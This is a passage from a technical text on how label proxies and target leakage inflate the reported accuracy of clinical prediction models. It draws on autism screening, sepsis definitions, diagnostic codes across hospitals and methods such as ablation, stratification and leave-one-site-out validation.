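Ablation measures how much a group of features contributes. The developer trains the same kind of model with and without the group and compares the scores. Removing features one at a time can mislead, because the model may get the same information from the remaining features.

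The CLEAR-RD audit merged its two datasets into 7,129 records and compared three sets of features. The demographic features were age in years, age group (toddler, child, adolescent or adult), sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism.

| Features | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Score, questionnaire items and demographics | 1.000 |
| Items and demographics, without the score | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 |

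Deleting the score achieves little if the items that produce it remain. If the score is the total of the ten items, even a simple additive model with the items and the age group should reproduce both cut-offs almost perfectly, so 0.946 is surprisingly low. The audit doesn't explain the shortfall, which may occur because the items and scores in the merged table don't match exactly.

The audit tested 16 models from three families. With demographics only, the best AUROC was 0.766 for conventional models, 0.727 for neural networks, and 0.743 for simple procedures that imitate the structure of language-model prompts without using a language model. Because these scores are within 0.04 of one another, the audit concludes that the features, rather than the choice of model, limit performance.

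That conclusion is reasonable, but agreement between models is no evidence that the features are legitimate. The leading models agreed even more closely when the score was among their features, since they all reached 1.000.

A much larger ablation shows the same pattern. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 442,067 people in an American telephone survey had ever had a heart attack. They sorted the features into tiers by risk of leakage before training any model, so the results could not influence the sorting. With all 39 features, ten kinds of model had AUROCs between 0.8905 and 0.8933. Removing two features, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, lowered the AUROCs to between 0.8395 and 0.8440.

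Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the loss of about 0.05 to leakage, and take its uniformity across models as evidence that the features, not the models, caused it. The ablation supports the claim about the features better than the claim about leakage. Removing any informative feature, legitimate or not, would probably lower the scores of all ten models by similar amounts. The case for leakage depends on what the two features mean. A heart attack often leads to a scan and a diagnosis of coronary disease, but angina can also precede a heart attack by years. A survey that records only whether people have ever had each condition can't show which came first. Either way, the angina question is of limited use in screening, because someone with diagnosed angina is already a heart patient.

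An ablation can also understate the problem when a dataset is easy. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), models without leaky features had accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5%. Adding features that define kidney disease raised these to 98.75% to 100%. The best clean model could gain at most 2.5 percentage points, so the small improvement doesn't mean that a model would rely little on the defining features.

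### How age revealed the source dataset

The CLEAR-RD audit describes its demographic set as free of leakage because none of the features is an input to the labelling rule. This is true within each dataset but not after merging. Toddlers needed a score above 3 for a positive label and older people needed at least 6, so the rule for the merged data depends on which questionnaire a person answered. Age group identifies the questionnaire exactly, because only the Q-CHAT-10 dataset contains toddlers, so it is a defining feature of the merged label.

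The two datasets also have different shares of positive labels: 728 of the 1,054 toddlers (69%), but only 1,804 of the 6,075 older people (30%). A model that labels every toddler positive and everyone else negative would have a sensitivity of 0.29 (728/2,532) and a specificity of 0.93 (4,271/4,597). Its AUROC would therefore be 0.61, even though it can't distinguish one toddler from another.

The audit raises this concern and tests it by removing the age features and by training and scoring models separately within each dataset.

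| Data and features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Merged data, all demographics | 0.766 |
| Merged data, without age group | 0.694 |
| Merged data, without age group or age | 0.536 |
| Toddlers only, all demographics | 0.615 |
| AQ-10 only, all demographics | 0.733 |

Scoring each dataset separately is a form of stratification, the method that the cancer study used when it separated tumours by grade.

Some arithmetic shows why the merged score is higher than both separate ones. The AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones in pairs, which divide like this in the merged data:

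| Positive case | Negative case | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AQ-10 | AQ-10 | 66.2% |
| Toddler | Toddler | 2.0% |
| Toddler | AQ-10 | 26.7% |
| AQ-10 | Toddler | 5.1% |

Suppose a model ranks every toddler above everyone else. It will get all the pairs in the third row right and all those in the fourth row wrong. If it ranks people within each dataset as well as the separate models did, its overall AUROC will be

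0.662 × 0.733 + 0.020 × 0.615 + 0.267 × 1 + 0.051 × 0 = 0.765

This is almost exactly the reported 0.766. Using age to identify the dataset is therefore enough to explain why merging raised the score, though the match doesn't prove that the model ranked people this way.

Age probably also accounts for much of the 0.733 score within the AQ-10 data, since sex, jaundice and family history contributed very little to the merged model. The AQ-10 data combine children, adolescents and adults, whose records may also have been collected in different ways. The audit did not train separate models for these three groups, so 0.733 is not a safe estimate of how well demographics can predict the label.

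The drop from 0.766 to 0.694 is also odd. All the toddlers are under three and everyone else is older, so a model without age group could still identify toddlers from their age in years. According to the audit, age group is informative in its own right. Age group may indicate something else about the source of a record, or some of the recorded ages may be wrong.

Stratified scoring revealed the problem here because somebody suspected the merging and had a record of where each person came from. It can't reveal a difference that nobody recorded, and scores for small groups are imprecise.

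### The steam-trap study

Steam traps are valves that drain condensed water from steam pipes while holding back the steam. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) trained models to recognise six conditions of these valves, such as stuck open or stuck closed. They used 6,354 time windows from two series of monitoring devices at a pharmaceutical plant in Barcelona. The features summarised temperature, ultrasound and the valve's opening and closing. The labels came from engineering rules that used the same signals, not from inspections of the valves.

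Malet and colleagues started with 117 candidate features and removed those that plainly recorded the label, an earlier prediction or a product of the rules, which left 108. In a stricter version, they removed another 27 that might also be proxies, including temperature differences, pulse counts and ratios.

| Features | Macro-F1, validation data | Macro-F1, test data |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0.955 | 0.882 |
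| 81 | 0.631 | 0.500 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate conditions, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. The model with 108 features also had a test accuracy of 98.5%, but Malet and colleagues don't report accuracy for the smaller set.

The fall in macro-F1 has at least two possible explanations. The 27 features may have let the model reconstruct the labelling rules without detecting any faults. Or they may have been the best physical evidence of a fault, which would give engineers good reason to use the same measurements in their rules. For example, a stuck-open valve lets hot steam through, so the temperature difference across it is evidence of the fault as well as the label. In both cases, removing the features lowers macro-F1 because the labels depend on them.

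Malet and colleagues point out that they removed the features all at once, so they can't say which ones mattered. Removing them one at a time would show this but would still not distinguish a proxy from a real signal, because one feature can be both. They also could not use a cross-tabulation, because they could not recover the original thresholds. An engineer would have to open some of the valves and record their true condition to separate the explanations. If the 27 features were useful evidence of faults, removing them would also lower a model's agreement with those records.

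Part of the fall may come from the scoring. Two of the six conditions, normal and stuck closed, reportedly never occurred in the validation or test data. The available code averages F1 over every condition that appears in either the labels or the predictions, so a model that predicts an absent condition even once gets a zero for that condition, which lowers its average. A model with a mean F1 of 0.75 on the four conditions present would have a macro-F1 of 0.50 if it also predicted both absent ones. Malet and colleagues couldn't confirm that this code produced the published scores, so it is unknown how much of the fall reflects worse predictions.

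### Varying how much a model encodes

Other columns may reveal what a removed column contained, and an image has no columns to remove. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for such cases. It varies how much information about an attribute, such as age, a neural network keeps in its internal values, and checks whether the gaps in performance between patients also change.

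Their main example is a network that reads chest X-rays and predicts whether a patient has fluid around the lungs. The procedure is:

1. Add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal values. A positive setting trains the network to keep more information about age, and a negative setting trains it to discard that information.
2. Train many versions. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and trained five networks with each.
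3. Freeze each network and train a simple model to predict age from its internal values. A small error means that the network has kept a lot of information about age. Their best dedicated age model had an average error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age every time had an error of 13.6 years.
4. Measure how strongly the network's sensitivity and false positive rate change with the patient's age.
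5. Calculate, across all the networks, the correlation between the error in predicting age and the size of the performance gap.

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age had smaller gaps, which Brown and colleagues take as the sign of a shortcut. To check the method, they removed some patients from the data to make the link between age and disease stronger or weaker.

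| Data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (patients with fluid 3 years older on average) | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased (11 years older) | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced (similar ages) | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The average AUROC was 0.882 on the original data and 0.901 on the biased data. A developer who looked only at this score would have preferred the biased version, which had the stronger shortcut.

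The experiment also shows that finding age information in a network's internal values does not establish that the network uses age as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks that retained similar amounts of information about age. Performance differed by about 47% per decade of age in networks trained on the biased data, but by only 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical-imaging models, combines searches for such information with fairness tests and other methods.

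A skin-disease model missed acne more often in older patients. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, so the model seemed likely to be using age as a shortcut. But the correlation was only −0.18 (p = 0.075), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the cause. Their conclusion is not very secure, because the correlation they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data was only slightly stronger.

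Shortcut testing needs a recorded attribute and a way to vary widely how much information about it the model encodes. It also measures performance against the recorded label, so labels that are less accurate for older patients would distort the measured gaps between age groups. It is unsuitable for finding defining features, because Brown and colleagues count an attribute as a shortcut only if using it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Bilirubin greatly improves a model's agreement with the liver score, so the test would not flag it.

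### What feature importance leaves out

SHAP, a widely used method for explaining models, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. It starts with the model's average output and adds the patient's feature values one at a time, recording how much each changes the output. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

Suppose a model's average output is 30%. Adding only the fact that a person is a toddler raises it to 65%, adding only a family history of autism raises it to 40%, and adding both raises it to 70%. "Toddler" contributes 35 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 32.5 points. Family history contributes 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 7.5 points. The two values add up to the full rise of 40 points.

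SHAP uses the model and the feature values, but no information about how the label was produced. A blood test and a copied diagnosis that have the same effect on the output receive the same SHAP value. SHAP can therefore show that a model relies on a feature, but not whether that reliance is legitimate.

In the CLEAR-RD audit, SHAP and permutation importance both ranked the age features highest. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how far the score falls. Shuffling age group lowered the AUROC by 0.194 and shuffling age by 0.153, while shuffling any other feature lowered it by no more than 0.012. Without the tests on the separate datasets, a reader could easily have taken this ranking as evidence about how autistic traits change with age.

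Permutation importance also differs from ablation. Retraining without age group reduced performance by only 0.072, presumably because a retrained model can learn to use age instead, whereas a finished model can't adapt when someone shuffles a feature.

The explanations can also be inaccurate. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two methods on an additive model whose true feature ranking they could read directly. SHAP's ranking correlated with the true one at 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten.

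Importance rankings are still a good guide to where a developer should look first, as they were for the critics of the hypertension model.

### Automated searches

Korkmaz's package runs several of these tests at once. Besides scoring single features, it searches for duplicate patients and shuffles the labels to check whether a model's score exceeds chance. In simulated data with no real signal, the shuffling test detected three kinds of leakage in 92% to 100% of cases, with false alarms in 7.8% of clean datasets. But when the features contained a real signal, the test often flagged clean data too, because a model can beat chance without leakage. Most clinical datasets contain some real signal, so a positive result is weak evidence of leakage in them.

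False alarms can reduce a model's performance if the software deletes the columns it flags. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) tested an automatic detector on models that make predictions from linked database tables. In one task with no planted leak, the detector removed 17 columns and the F1 score fell from 0.722 to 0.622. With 20 leaking columns planted in the same task, the F1 score was 0.470, and it didn't recover after the detector removed 23 columns.

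Language models could supply some of the knowledge that statistical searches lack, such as which drugs treat high blood pressure. There is still little evidence on how well they review features. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote new features for database prediction tasks. The researchers inspected a record of the agent's actions and prompted it to check its own work, and found two features that used information from the future.

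Both features were supposed to summarise past labels by week. But if a prediction date fell mid-week, the weekly figure could include labels from later that week. The features' names suggested ordinary historical rates, so a reviewer with only the feature list would probably have missed the problem. The check doesn't show how many errors the agent could find alone, because people also reviewed its work, and nobody knows how many errors remained.

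The table below matches the tests to the ways a feature becomes a proxy. "Size only" means a test can measure how much a feature matters but not whether it is a proxy.

| Test | Input to the label's rule | Recorded after the outcome | Reflects a clinician's suspicion | Rated by someone who knew the diagnosis | Link differs between populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | No | No | No | No | No |
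| Scoring each feature alone | If one input dominates | If common and close to the outcome | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Cross-tabulation | If someone guesses the rule | Only for copies of the label | No | No | No |
| Two-step additive model | For most additive rules | Only for near-copies of the label | No | No | No |
| Group ablation | Size only | Size only | Size only | Size only | Size only |
| Scoring within strata | If the rule differs between recorded groups | No | If the data record the clinician's action | If some raters were blinded and the data record which | If the data record the populations |
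| Shortcut testing | No | No | Untested | No | If the data record the attribute |
| SHAP and other importance methods | Size only | Size only | Size only | Size only | Size only |
| Storage-time check | No | Yes | No | If staff stored the rating after the prediction time | No |

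## What diverse and independent data can reveal

New data can expose some label proxies that no test on the development data will find. Which ones depends on what is new about the data:

- New patients may come from the same hospital and years as the training patients, as in a random held-out split.
- They may come from the same hospital in a later period.
- They may come from another site.
- The labels may come from another process, such as a specialist's diagnosis in place of a formula.

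Data that are independent in one way may not be independent in another. For example, a hospital on another continent may label its patients with the same formula used to label the training data.

| What is new | Input to the label's rule | Recorded after the outcome | Reflects a clinician's suspicion | Rated by someone who knew the diagnosis | Link differs between populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
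| Patients only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Period | If the rule changed | If the data arrive live | If practice changed | If the new raters are blinded | If the patients changed |
| Site | If the site uses another rule | If the data arrive live | If practice differs | If the new raters are blinded | If the link differs there |
| Labelling process | If the rule and the condition disagree | No | For cases nobody suspected | Only with new, blinded ratings | No |

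Testing on data from a later period can reveal a shortcut only if something relevant has changed. The Duke team's sepsis model did just as well on later patients, because the team had cut those patients' records in the same way, and it failed only when data arrived live. Testing on another hospital's archive has the same limit, since that hospital also finalises its diagnostic codes after discharge.

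An independent label can't expose every shortcut either. Suppose researchers confirm every death in a dataset against a national register, which is independent of the hospital's records. A code for brain death will still predict the confirmed deaths just as well as the recorded ones.

### Why a new hospital may prove little

Suppose a model trained on Sepsis-3 labels has all the measurements that the Sepsis-3 rule uses, and has learned the rule. Researchers then test it at a hospital in another country, where patients are older and sepsis is twice as common. If that hospital records the same measurements and computes its labels with the same rule, the model's predictions will match the labels as closely as before, and testing at ten more such hospitals would give the same result.

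Let f be the model's answer for a patient, r the rule's answer and d the patient's true condition, each a yes or a no. If f differs from d, then either f differs from r or r differs from d. The model's true error rate therefore has an upper limit, and similar reasoning gives a lower one:

P(r ≠ d) − P(f ≠ r) ≤ P(f ≠ d) ≤ P(r ≠ d) + P(f ≠ r)

External validation against the rule measures only how often the model disagrees with the rule, P(f ≠ r). If the model disagrees with the rule for 3% of patients and the rule is wrong for 18%, the model is wrong for between 15% and 21%. Estimating the rule's 18% error rate requires some information about d, the patients' true status.

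A failure at the new hospital would be more informative than a success. A model that had learned only the infection criterion of Sepsis-3, which was nearly enough to determine the label in the Mannheim unit, would lose accuracy on an ordinary ward. Testing at a new site can expose a model that has learned only part of the labelling rule, but not one that has learned the whole rule.

### Autism models that passed abroad and then met a diagnosis

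In *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025) tested models first on data from a different site, and then on data where both the site and the label differed. For the first test, they trained one model on the New Zealand toddler data that the CLEAR-RD audit also used, and another on data from 506 toddlers from Saudi Arabia. In both datasets, a child's label was positive if the ten-item questionnaire score was above 3. They reduced each model to four questions and tested it on the other country's data.

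They then tested both models on 252 Polish toddlers. Clinicians had diagnosed 135 of these children with autism, using the ADOS, the ADI-R and their own judgement, and the other 117 were developing typically.

| Test data | Source of the label | AUROC, New Zealand model | AUROC, Saudi model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training country, cross-validation | Questionnaire score | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The other training country | Questionnaire score | 0.96 | 0.95 |
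| Poland | Clinicians' diagnosis | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Both models did noticeably worse when tested against clinicians' diagnoses, but their results barely changed between New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, despite the differences in language, culture and recruitment method. A researcher who tested only the change of country would have reported a successful external validation.

The new label may not explain the whole fall, since the population changed too. The Polish children came from specialist centres in Warsaw, while the New Zealand data came from a phone app that probably attracted worried parents. The estimates are also imprecise, with a reported margin of 0.13 around the 0.85. A model trained directly on the Polish diagnoses reached 0.91 with four questions. If four answers can't do much better than that on the Polish data, about half of the New Zealand model's fall from 0.96 to 0.85 reflects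 a harder task, and the rest reflects training on the wrong label. The Polish data include answers to the same ten questions, so researchers could separate these effects better by computing the questionnaire label for the Polish children and scoring the models against both labels.

Tuning a model on rule-derived labels can also lead to many false alarms elsewhere. Sollis and colleagues used the Saudi data to choose a lower alarm threshold for the New Zealand model. On the Saudi data, this threshold gave a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 71%. In Poland, it gave a specificity of 50%, so the model flagged half of the children who didn't have autism.

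They also suggest that the questions both models kept may be robust markers of autism. The results section lists these as pretend play, following another person's gaze and simple gestures, but the discussion lists eye contact instead of gestures. Both models learned to predict the total of the same ten answers, so even perfect agreement between them would show which questions best predict that total but would be weak evidence about autism.

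### Sepsis according to a rule and according to doctors

Sepsis has no confirmatory test, as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* points out, so the usual alternative to labelling by rule is a doctor's judgement. Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues collected such judgements in the Mannheim unit for *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (2022). Every day at 2 pm for almost a year, a senior intensivist recorded a working diagnosis for each patient. The five options ranged from neither sepsis nor systemic inflammation to septic shock, and the doctors received no instructions on how to choose.

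The researchers then computed Sepsis-3 and an older consensus definition, Sepsis-1/2, from the same patients' records and compared the results with the doctors' diagnoses. A definition counted as detecting the onset of sepsis only if the patient met it within the 24 hours before the doctor first recorded sepsis.

| What the rule had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at any point in the stay (Sepsis-3) | 67% | 94% |
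| Onset of sepsis (both definitions) | 53–57% | 82–86% |
| Onset, sepsis present on admission | 59–66% | 89–91% |
| Onset, sepsis that developed in the unit | 29–38% | 85–89% |

A model that copied Sepsis-3 perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 at every hospital that labels patients by that rule. Against the Mannheim doctors, its AUROC for sepsis at any point would be about 0.80, the average of 67% and 94%. It would do worst on sepsis that develops during the stay, where an early warning would be most useful.

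The rule and the doctors disagree partly because the rule checks only whether infection and organ dysfunction occur together, while a doctor judges whether the infection caused the dysfunction. In this unit, patients had an organ-dysfunction score of at least 2 on 89.5% of the occasions when doctors recorded no sepsis. The score was also at least 2 on 153 of the 157 occasions when a doctor suspected an infection but didn't diagnose sepsis. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the doctors had another explanation for the failing organs, such as a brain haemorrhage.

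The two consensus definitions agreed almost completely (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but both missed about a third of the stays in which doctors diagnosed sepsis. Both require suspected infection, which the researchers inferred from the same orders for antibiotics and cultures. A second rule that shares its main criterion with the first is therefore a poor substitute for an independent label.

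The doctors' diagnoses can also be wrong. Three raters agreed almost perfectly on whether patients had sepsis, but colleagues in one unit may share habits. The raters had also seen the laboratory results that a model would use, so their label is independent of the formula but not of the measurements. A model trained on that label could learn to imitate their opinions. Even so, the doctors had examined the patients, which gave them information that neither rule used.

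### Small changes in the definition

Researchers who apply the same definition at two hospitals may still produce different labels. Sepsis-3, for example, doesn't specify exactly when sepsis begins. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found three versions in published work, dating onset to the organ dysfunction, the suspicion of infection, or whichever came first. Using MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the Boston database, they trained three kinds of model on each version to predict sepsis six hours ahead.

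| Model | Onset at organ dysfunction | Onset at suspicion | Onset at the earlier of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

Changing the definition moved the AUROC by up to about 0.06, and changing the model by up to about 0.05. The weakest model on the easiest definition (0.844) scored higher than the strongest model on the hardest one (0.829). A reader comparing two papers that used different definitions could easily prefer the worse model.

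Much of the difference came from which patients remained in the study. The researchers excluded anyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, so versions that put onset earlier excluded more people. When they applied the strictest exclusions to all three versions, the gap between them shrank from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.040 to 0.022 for the decision trees. Two hospitals could therefore use the same formula and model but report different scores because they excluded different patients.

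Larger changes of definition can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the revised Epic model on Sepsis-3 labels from a Massachusetts health system. They tested it there the following year on 198,494 hospital visits, hiding its scores from clinicians so that alerts couldn't affect the labels. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.85 for a definition used in national surveillance, and 0.94 for one based on an American quality measure.

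The model's ranking of patients was thus most accurate when judged against a label it had never trained on. That label marked only 1.2% of visits, compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3, and the patients it marked may have been sicker and easier to recognise. Testing against several labels can reveal a model that works under only one definition. But all three labels are formulas applied to the same records, so good results on all of them don't show that the model detects sepsis.

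### One code at two children's hospitals

Diagnostic codes create a related problem, because hospitals differ in how readily they assign them. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions that a blood test can identify. The data covered 59,298 admissions at a children's hospital in Toronto, 24,639 at Stanford's children's hospital and 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford. The table shows three of the conditions at the two children's hospitals.

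| Condition | Toronto, by code | Stanford, by code | Toronto, by blood test | Stanford, by blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.3% | 4.6% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| High potassium | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Low platelets | 0.3% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 15.6% |

Low platelets were almost 30 times as common at Stanford as in Toronto according to the codes, but slightly more common in Toronto according to the blood tests. The hospitals had different normal ranges for some tests, and Toronto tested its patients less often, but neither difference comes close to explaining a gap of this size.

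A model that detected every child with the abnormal kidney test and no one else would make no errors at Stanford or in Toronto, but it would seem to perform much worse in Toronto if the hospitals' codes were used as the label. At Stanford, blood tests identify 2,266 children and codes identify 1,139, so at most 50% of the model's alarms could count as correct. In Toronto, the figures are 4,553 and 176, so at most 4% could.

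A model may therefore perform worse at a new site because it relied on a shortcut, because the patients are harder to classify, or because the label means something different there. One way to tell which is to check the codes against an independent measurement at both sites, as Guo and colleagues did.

The same uncertainty applies when codes are used as features. At Stanford, hospital units with more abnormal blood tests tended to have more of the matching codes (correlations of 0.51 to 0.87). In Toronto the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.36, so a missing code there gives very little information about a child's blood test results.

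### When more sites help and when they harm

Training on several hospitals can weaken a shortcut if its link to the label differs between them. In the earlier two-feature example, marker M agreed with the label in 95% of patients at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, while sign C agreed in 80% at both. If a developer pools equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, M agrees with the label in only 72.5% of them. Its weight falls from 2.94 to 0.97, below C's weight of 1.39, so the model follows C and is right for 80% of patients at both hospitals.

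This works only if the model can't tell the hospitals apart. If another feature, such as a local test or a unit of measurement, reveals the hospital, the model can follow M at the first hospital and C at the second. At a third hospital that resembles the first in that feature, it would follow M again.

Pooling data from two hospitals can also create a shortcut that neither hospital's data had alone. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are ill at A and 100 are ill at B. At both hospitals, sign C is present in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The model marks a patient as ill if it estimates a risk above 50%.

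| Patient | Risk if the model can't identify the hospital | Risk at A if it can | Risk at B if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| C present | 57% | 73% | 31% |
| C absent | 8% | 14% | 3% |

Without the hospital's identity, the model finds 80% of the ill patients at each site and classifies 80% of all patients correctly. With it, overall accuracy rises to 85%, but the model marks everyone at B as healthy, including all 100 ill patients. The separate risk estimates for A and B are accurate, so a hospital's disease rate can be legitimate information if the model is used only at those hospitals and clinicians choose a sensible threshold for each. The disease rate becomes a shortcut when the model is used at a hospital that looks like B but has A's disease rate.

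Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured this effect in four large collections of chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect each of eight findings, such as pneumonia, and to detect any disease at all. For each pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on data from one hospital with a network trained on data from both, testing each on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups (ill and healthy at each hospital) and recorded each network's accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

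Adding the second hospital's data lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the network had then trained on data from both test hospitals. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant, the share rose to 51%. Results tended to be worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital's disease rate would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The networks could recognise the hospital. A separate network trained to do so identified which of the four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time, using only a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

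Part of the decline may occur simply because adding many healthy patients lowers the average predicted risk, which pushes more ill patients below a fixed threshold even if the network can't recognise the hospital. The networks' median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was also only 16% to start with. Zech and colleagues, whom Compton and colleagues cite, had earlier found that pooling two sources raised the average accuracy and AUROC. Both results can be true, as in the example of hospitals A and B.

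One remedy is to balance the disease rates by discarding some healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. This improved the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but the balanced network beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it discarded useful data.

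Curated features can reveal a record's source as well as pixels can. In *Label leakage unmasked*, age group revealed the source of records in the merged autism data.

### Leave-one-site-out validation

A random split of pooled data puts patients from every hospital in both the training and the test set, so it rewards a model for recognising hospitals. Leave-one-site-out validation avoids this by testing each hospital with a model that has never used its data:

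1. Check that every site measures the features and defines the label in the same way, and write down any differences. Assign patients who appear at several sites to one of them.
2. Set aside all the data from one site.
3. Develop the model on the remaining sites. This includes choosing features, filling in missing values, tuning the settings and setting the alarm threshold. Tuning should also leave out one of the remaining sites at a time, because a random split would favour settings that exploit site identity.
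4. Test the finished model once on the site set aside. Record the AUROC, the sensitivity at the chosen threshold, and how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every site has been the test site.
6. Report each site's result separately, next to the result of an ordinary random split.

Suppose a model trained on data from five hospitals has an AUROC of 0.90 with a random split, and 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.62 when each hospital is left out in turn. The average of the five, 0.81, is lower than four of the results and much higher than the fifth. The first four results suggest that the model depends modestly on local patterns. The developer should find out what is different about the fifth hospital, which could be its patients, its clinical practice or its labels.

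Developers usually train the final model on all the sites afterwards. The five scores then estimate how well the training method works at a new hospital, but five is a small sample of hospitals, however many patients each one has. Testing this way also can't reveal a labelling rule that all five hospitals share.

### What the reporting and appraisal standards ask

Two recent standards include routine questions about some of these concerns. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. They should define the outcome and every predictor, state how and when they measured each one, and describe any blinding. They should also report how the evaluation data differ from the development data in setting, patients, predictors and outcome.

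PROBAST+AI, the 2025 tool that the kidney-disease reviewers used, covers the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers consider whether researchers assessed the predictors in the same way for everyone and without knowing the outcome, and whether the predictors will be available when the model runs. They also consider whether the outcome's definition is suitable and excludes the predictors, whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors, and whether the time between assessing the predictors and determining the outcome was appropriate.

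These questions cover defining features, late entries and unblinded ratings if the researchers knew about the problem and reported it. The papers on kidney disease almost never reported enough about their features for a clear judgement. A doctor's test order could also pass the questions about predictors, because the hospital stores it on time and the doctor doesn't yet know the outcome.

Following a reporting standard doesn't make a label valid. A paper can satisfy the request for a clear definition by stating that its label is a questionnaire score above 3 and that the answers to the same questions are among its features. Readers could then see that the high accuracy is circular, but the disclosure wouldn't improve the model.

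### What an independent label costs

The Mannheim survey produced 7,291 completed questionnaires for 798 stays in one 22-bed unit. At one minute each, they would have taken about 120 hours of senior doctors' time. The survey also seems to have changed the care it was measuring. Five of six intensivists interviewed about it said it had influenced how they assessed patients and made treatment decisions.

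Another approach is to have experts review only suspected cases. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a hospital where a specialist sepsis unit assessed patients within hours of an alert from any of six detection routes. The researchers dated each case to the unit's decision and used only data from the preceding 48 hours, which excludes codes assigned after discharge. But the unit's criteria include temperature, white blood cells and creatinine, so the label still overlaps with features that models commonly use. The experts would also never see patients whom all six routes missed.

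Testing a model takes far fewer independent labels than training one. Suppose a rule marks 500 of 10,000 patients as ill. Experts review a random 200 of these patients and confirm 160, which suggests about 400 true cases among the 500. They also review a random 400 of the 9,500 unmarked patients and find 8 cases, which suggests about 190 more. The rule's estimated sensitivity is therefore

400 / (400 + 190) = 68%

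The 600 reviews give only a rough estimate of the rule's sensitivity, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, because the estimate of missed cases rests on 8 patients. Even the top of that range is too low for the rule to be finding nearly everyone. If the experts had reviewed only marked patients, they would have learned nothing about the missed cases. Experts should also review patients without seeing the model's output or the rule's answer.

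When no independent label is possible, a developer can choose an outcome that needs less interpretation. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, notes that death in hospital usually has the same definition everywhere, even though its rate varies. But many patients die without sepsis, and many survive it, so a model that predicts death can't replace one that detects sepsis.

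Changing the target in this way can also become an excuse for keeping a label that doesn't match the clinical goal. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues looked for this mismatch in ten papers on clinical tools that use the text of patient records. In the cases they found, developers had chosen the label based on the data they could get, then used other goals to justify continuing. Vague descriptions of what the model did could hide the mismatch. Kernahan and colleagues also mention an American tool for finding patients with high care needs. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims for treatment, so it predicted who had received care rather than who needed it.

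A more honest option is to keep the rule-derived label and limit what is claimed for the model. In the last stage of the CLEAR-RD audit, developers write a statement that distinguishes the rule's output from a confirmed diagnosis and identifies the assessment needed to validate the model. For the toddler data, they would state that the model predicts a questionnaire result and would have to be compared with clinicians' diagnoses before being used to predict autism.
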